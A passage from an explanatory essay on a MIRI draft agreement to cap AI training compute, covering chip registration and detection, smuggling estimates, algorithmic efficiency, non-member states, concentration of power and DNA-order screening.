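| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations, to modify a model older than the agreement | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

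To enforce the limits, the coalition would control the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect almost all private owners. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even broken chips would count until inspectors had certified their destruction.

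Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards and restrict research into more efficient training. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, suggests that the United States and China start gradually, first tracking chips at home, then warning each other of large training runs, and only later negotiating limits.

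Scher and colleagues write that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using open weights that have already been released, though they could prevent large modifications. The draft agreement would therefore consolidate hardware mainly to prevent new capabilities, and would reverse little of the spread that has already happened. Scher and colleagues use this as an argument against waiting, because once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control the use of chips as well as training, which would take more intrusive inspections.

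### Comparison with the smallpox registry

WHO also began with a register and then moved scattered stocks of smallpox virus to a few approved places, which cut the number of laboratories known to hold it from 75 to two.

| | Smallpox virus | AI chips under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Holders | Laboratories, most with little use for the virus | Mainly large companies that earn money from their chips |
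| How to find them | Letters to governments and laboratories, and a search of published papers | Compulsory reports, sales records, satellites, electricity use and inspections |
| Why they would agree | Rising safety costs, and access to the two centres for approved work | They keep their chips and the permitted uses, and face penalties if they refuse |
| How a hidden stock would show | Chance finds and defectors | Gaps in sales records, unexplained electricity use and whistleblowers |
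| Whether a hidden stock can grow | Yes, from a single vial | Only if the holder obtains more chips |

Large clusters are much easier to find than a vial in a freezer. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. A site with 10,000 H100s therefore needs

10,000 × 700 W × 2 = 14 megawatts

Sixteen H100s need only about 22 kilowatts, no more than some electric car chargers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000 H100 equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

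Their timetable reflects this, with authorities finding clusters above 10,000 on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Finding the rest would take up to two years, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's own 120-day deadline for the register. WHO had the same experience with smallpox, where most holders gave up the virus quickly and the last few took years.

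Persuading the holders would be much harder than it was for WHO. Laboratories gave up smallpox virus as it was losing its value, while demand for AI chips is still growing. Remote use of a monitored site resembles the access WHO offered scientists in Atlanta and Moscow, but the draft would ban training better models, one of the main uses of a large cluster. Companies would probably comply only if their governments forced them to, and a government would do that only if it feared advanced AI more than falling behind.

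Inspectors could check that a declaration of AI chips is complete more easily than they could for stocks of the smallpox virus, because chip production is concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors could compare the number of chips made with the number declared or destroyed, much as they compared South Africa's uranium with the output of its enrichment plant. As in South Africa, the comparison would have a margin of error, and an error of 1% in a stock of 22 million H100 equivalents would leave 220,000 unaccounted for.

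### Where the chips are

The figure of 22 million is a rough estimate of the world's stock at the end of 2025. It follows from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts 660,000 H100 equivalents at about 3% of the total. The stock has grown quickly since. Epoch AI found that it tripled during 2025, so about 15 million of the 22 million were new that year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, sales measured by computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued through 2026, the stock is now approaching

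22 million + 2.5 × 15 million ≈ 60 million

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The US government could therefore bring most of the world's stock under inspection by regulating those five companies. This would also reach many of the leading developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use.

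The chips are also concentrated in sites that outsiders can identify. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power, even though its researchers have no authority to demand records or enter buildings.

Estimates for China are less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two. One analyst added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and the use of Western cloud services, and got 2.7 million H100 equivalents. Another estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs and got 2.8 million. They did not share their results until both had finished, so the agreement is encouraging, though the second analyst warns that their errors may have cancelled out. Even with an accurate total, inspectors would not know where the chips are.

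### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them anyway. Epoch AI estimated the number smuggled by the end of 2025 in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and journalists described as diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000 H100 equivalents. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the uncertainty is about how many cases went undetected.

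Trade records also show the kind of discrepancy that inspectors would look for under an agreement. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Prosecutors have continued to bring cases. In August 2026 Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, over the alleged illegal sale of 130 advanced servers to Chinese customers (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). In October US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian company accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

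An agreement that included China could make smuggled chips easier to find. Selling them is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them and the Chinese government could trace many of the buyers if it wanted to. But other governments would have to trust China to declare chips that it benefits from keeping secret.

### What sixteen chips can do

The limit of 16 H100 equivalents has very different effects on training and on use. Suppose each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and training makes use of half of that. The largest run in Epoch AI's published summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. On 16 chips it would take

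5 × 10^26 / (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 2,000 years

Newer models may need less computation. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes a recent statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2,000 years |
| Upper figure for most of Anthropic's 2026 models | 10^26 | 400 years |
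| The draft's limit for new models | 10^24 | 4 years |
| The draft's limit for modifying old models | 10^23 | 145 days |
| Level at which approval is needed | 10^22 | 14 days |

Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which is twice as fast and halves these times.

Running a finished model takes far less computing. Suppose the model needs 6 × 10^10 operations for each word or piece of a word, and the chips work at only 10% of their capacity because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Sixteen chips then produce

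16 × 10^15 × 0.1 / (6 × 10^10) ≈ 27,000 words or word-pieces a second

That is as much text as several thousand people talking at once. A model ten times as demanding would still produce about 2,700 a second. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte each.

Consolidation would therefore restrain new training far more than the use of existing copies. It could still prevent some large-scale misuse, since a criminal would need many chips to run a million copies of a model at once, but it would do little to stop a small group that needs one capable model for a few weeks.

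A hidden cluster is a greater threat to the limits on training. To finish a run of 10^26 operations in one year, a secret project would need

10^26 / (10^15 × 0.5 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 6,300 chips

This is fewer than the 10,000 chips that intelligence services can probably find, and about 1% of the number that smugglers are thought to have taken to China. backslashN calls Anthropic's figure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring chips. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replies that the statement covers most of the company's 2026 models, so the most capable ones may have used more. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 32,000 chips for a year. A project of either size would also need many people and a lot of equipment, which would give investigators other ways to find it.

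Declared chips could also return to training quickly. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, which in principle could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a little over three days. If a government expelled the inspectors, others would have very little time to respond. The reversal would be even quicker to undo than South Africa's, which left the uranium in the country but would have required building new weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Destroying the chips and the factories could raise the rebuilding time to a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and they doubt that governments would accept that loss.

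### Efficiency gains

A fixed limit on chips also becomes weaker as developers learn to train models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability have fallen about threefold a year. To keep the same control over what people can train, governments would have to reduce the 16-chip limit at the same rate. After n years it would be

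16 / 3^n

which reaches a single H100 after about two and a half years. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the power of most home computers, so these would come within the limit one or two years later. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor people's home computers, even if it worked.

The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview many of them. But inspectors would be looking for ideas, which use no electricity and leave no sales records. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Governments also could not withdraw methods that researchers have already published.

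The threefold figure may overstate what a small cluster gains. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Sixteen chips running for a year provide about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, 1/400 of a 10^26 run. Such a cluster could match today's 10^26 models after about five and a half years if efficiency triples every year, or after nearly nine if it only doubles. Either way, chip controls cause a delay, and its length depends on how well governments can slow research.

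The price of using a model is falling even faster. Epoch AI reports that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Part of the decline comes from training smaller models to match older ones, and the draft would restrict that training. Better software for running existing weights would remain legal unless the coalition treated it as dangerous research.

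### Countries outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer might catch up within a couple of years. A coalition would therefore have to bring in other countries or hold them back.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, members would share computing power for approved uses and help poorer countries pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and the machines for making them, and members could ban imports of their AI services. MIRI argues that these countries' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the draft would allow sanctions, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on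 its facilities.

The first part of this is plausible because a country without TSMC's chips or ASML's machines would struggle to replace them. The threat of force is less convincing against a state with nuclear weapons. The comparison with the NPT also weakens the case for the draft. That treaty has survived although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left to build weapons. MIRI believes that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so on its own assumptions even one such exception could make the agreement fail.

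### Who would hold the power

The draft would give the American and Chinese governments a great deal of power over everyone else. They would start as the only members of its executive council, each with a veto, and their inspectors would have to approve medium-sized training runs in every member country. Governments would also monitor AI researchers and restrict what they publish.

Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse such powers, but think the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They propose narrow legal authority, transparency and joint control as safeguards, and point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. How convincing this argument is depends on how likely superintelligence is. Someone who expects it soon may reasonably prefer two governments to one company.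 Someone worried mainly about misuse of present models has less reason to accept the draft, which creates a new concentration of power and leaves most of those models in circulation.

Chip ownership is already concentrated, so the agreement would mainly add government control to corporate control. The suspension of Fable 5 showed how suddenly a government might use such control. Under the draft, a similar decision could affect every large cluster in the coalition.

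### Screening DNA orders

Governments can also control the materials needed to make a virus with an AI model's help. These include DNA, which most laboratories buy from companies that make it to order, as the team that recreated horsepox did. Companies that screen their orders compare each requested sequence with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Screening works whether the customer's advice came from an open model, a hosted one or a textbook.

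At the start of 2026 such screening was still largely voluntary. A 2024 US framework required federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not bind other buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law.

A buyer could get around voluntary screening by ordering from a company that does not screen, splitting an order between several companies, or using a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. A legal requirement to screen would help prevent the first, and companies could detect some split orders if they shared information. Screening is still much easier to introduce than a register of the world's chips, because it affects few legitimate customers, does not require anyone to find existing stocks, and can start in one country while others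 are still deciding.

### Whether old models become less dangerous

A lost copy of a model may matter less over time, because its weights stay the same while defences improve. Suppose an old model can find 1,000 flaws in a widely used program. If the developers use the same model or a better one to fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, about 60 are left after a year. But new code brings new flaws. If each quarter adds 50 that the old model can find, the number levels off at about 100 instead of falling towards zero, because the developers are then adding flaws as fast as they fix them.

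This argument supports giving defenders early access to the best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. It also depends on fixes reaching users quickly, as the open model GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. People who update late are most at risk, and some devices never receive updates.

Scher and colleagues doubt that better defences would be enough against more advanced AI. They expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to favour the attacker, and think attackers may have a period of advantage even where defence eventually wins. A browser company can send a fix to hundreds of millions of users within days, but developing, making and distributing a vaccine against a new virus for that many people takes far longer.

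An old model can also become more dangerous. Users can connect it to better tools or train it further, and 16 chips are enough for a good deal of this training. The world can also become more vulnerable to the model, as happened with smallpox after routine vaccination ended.
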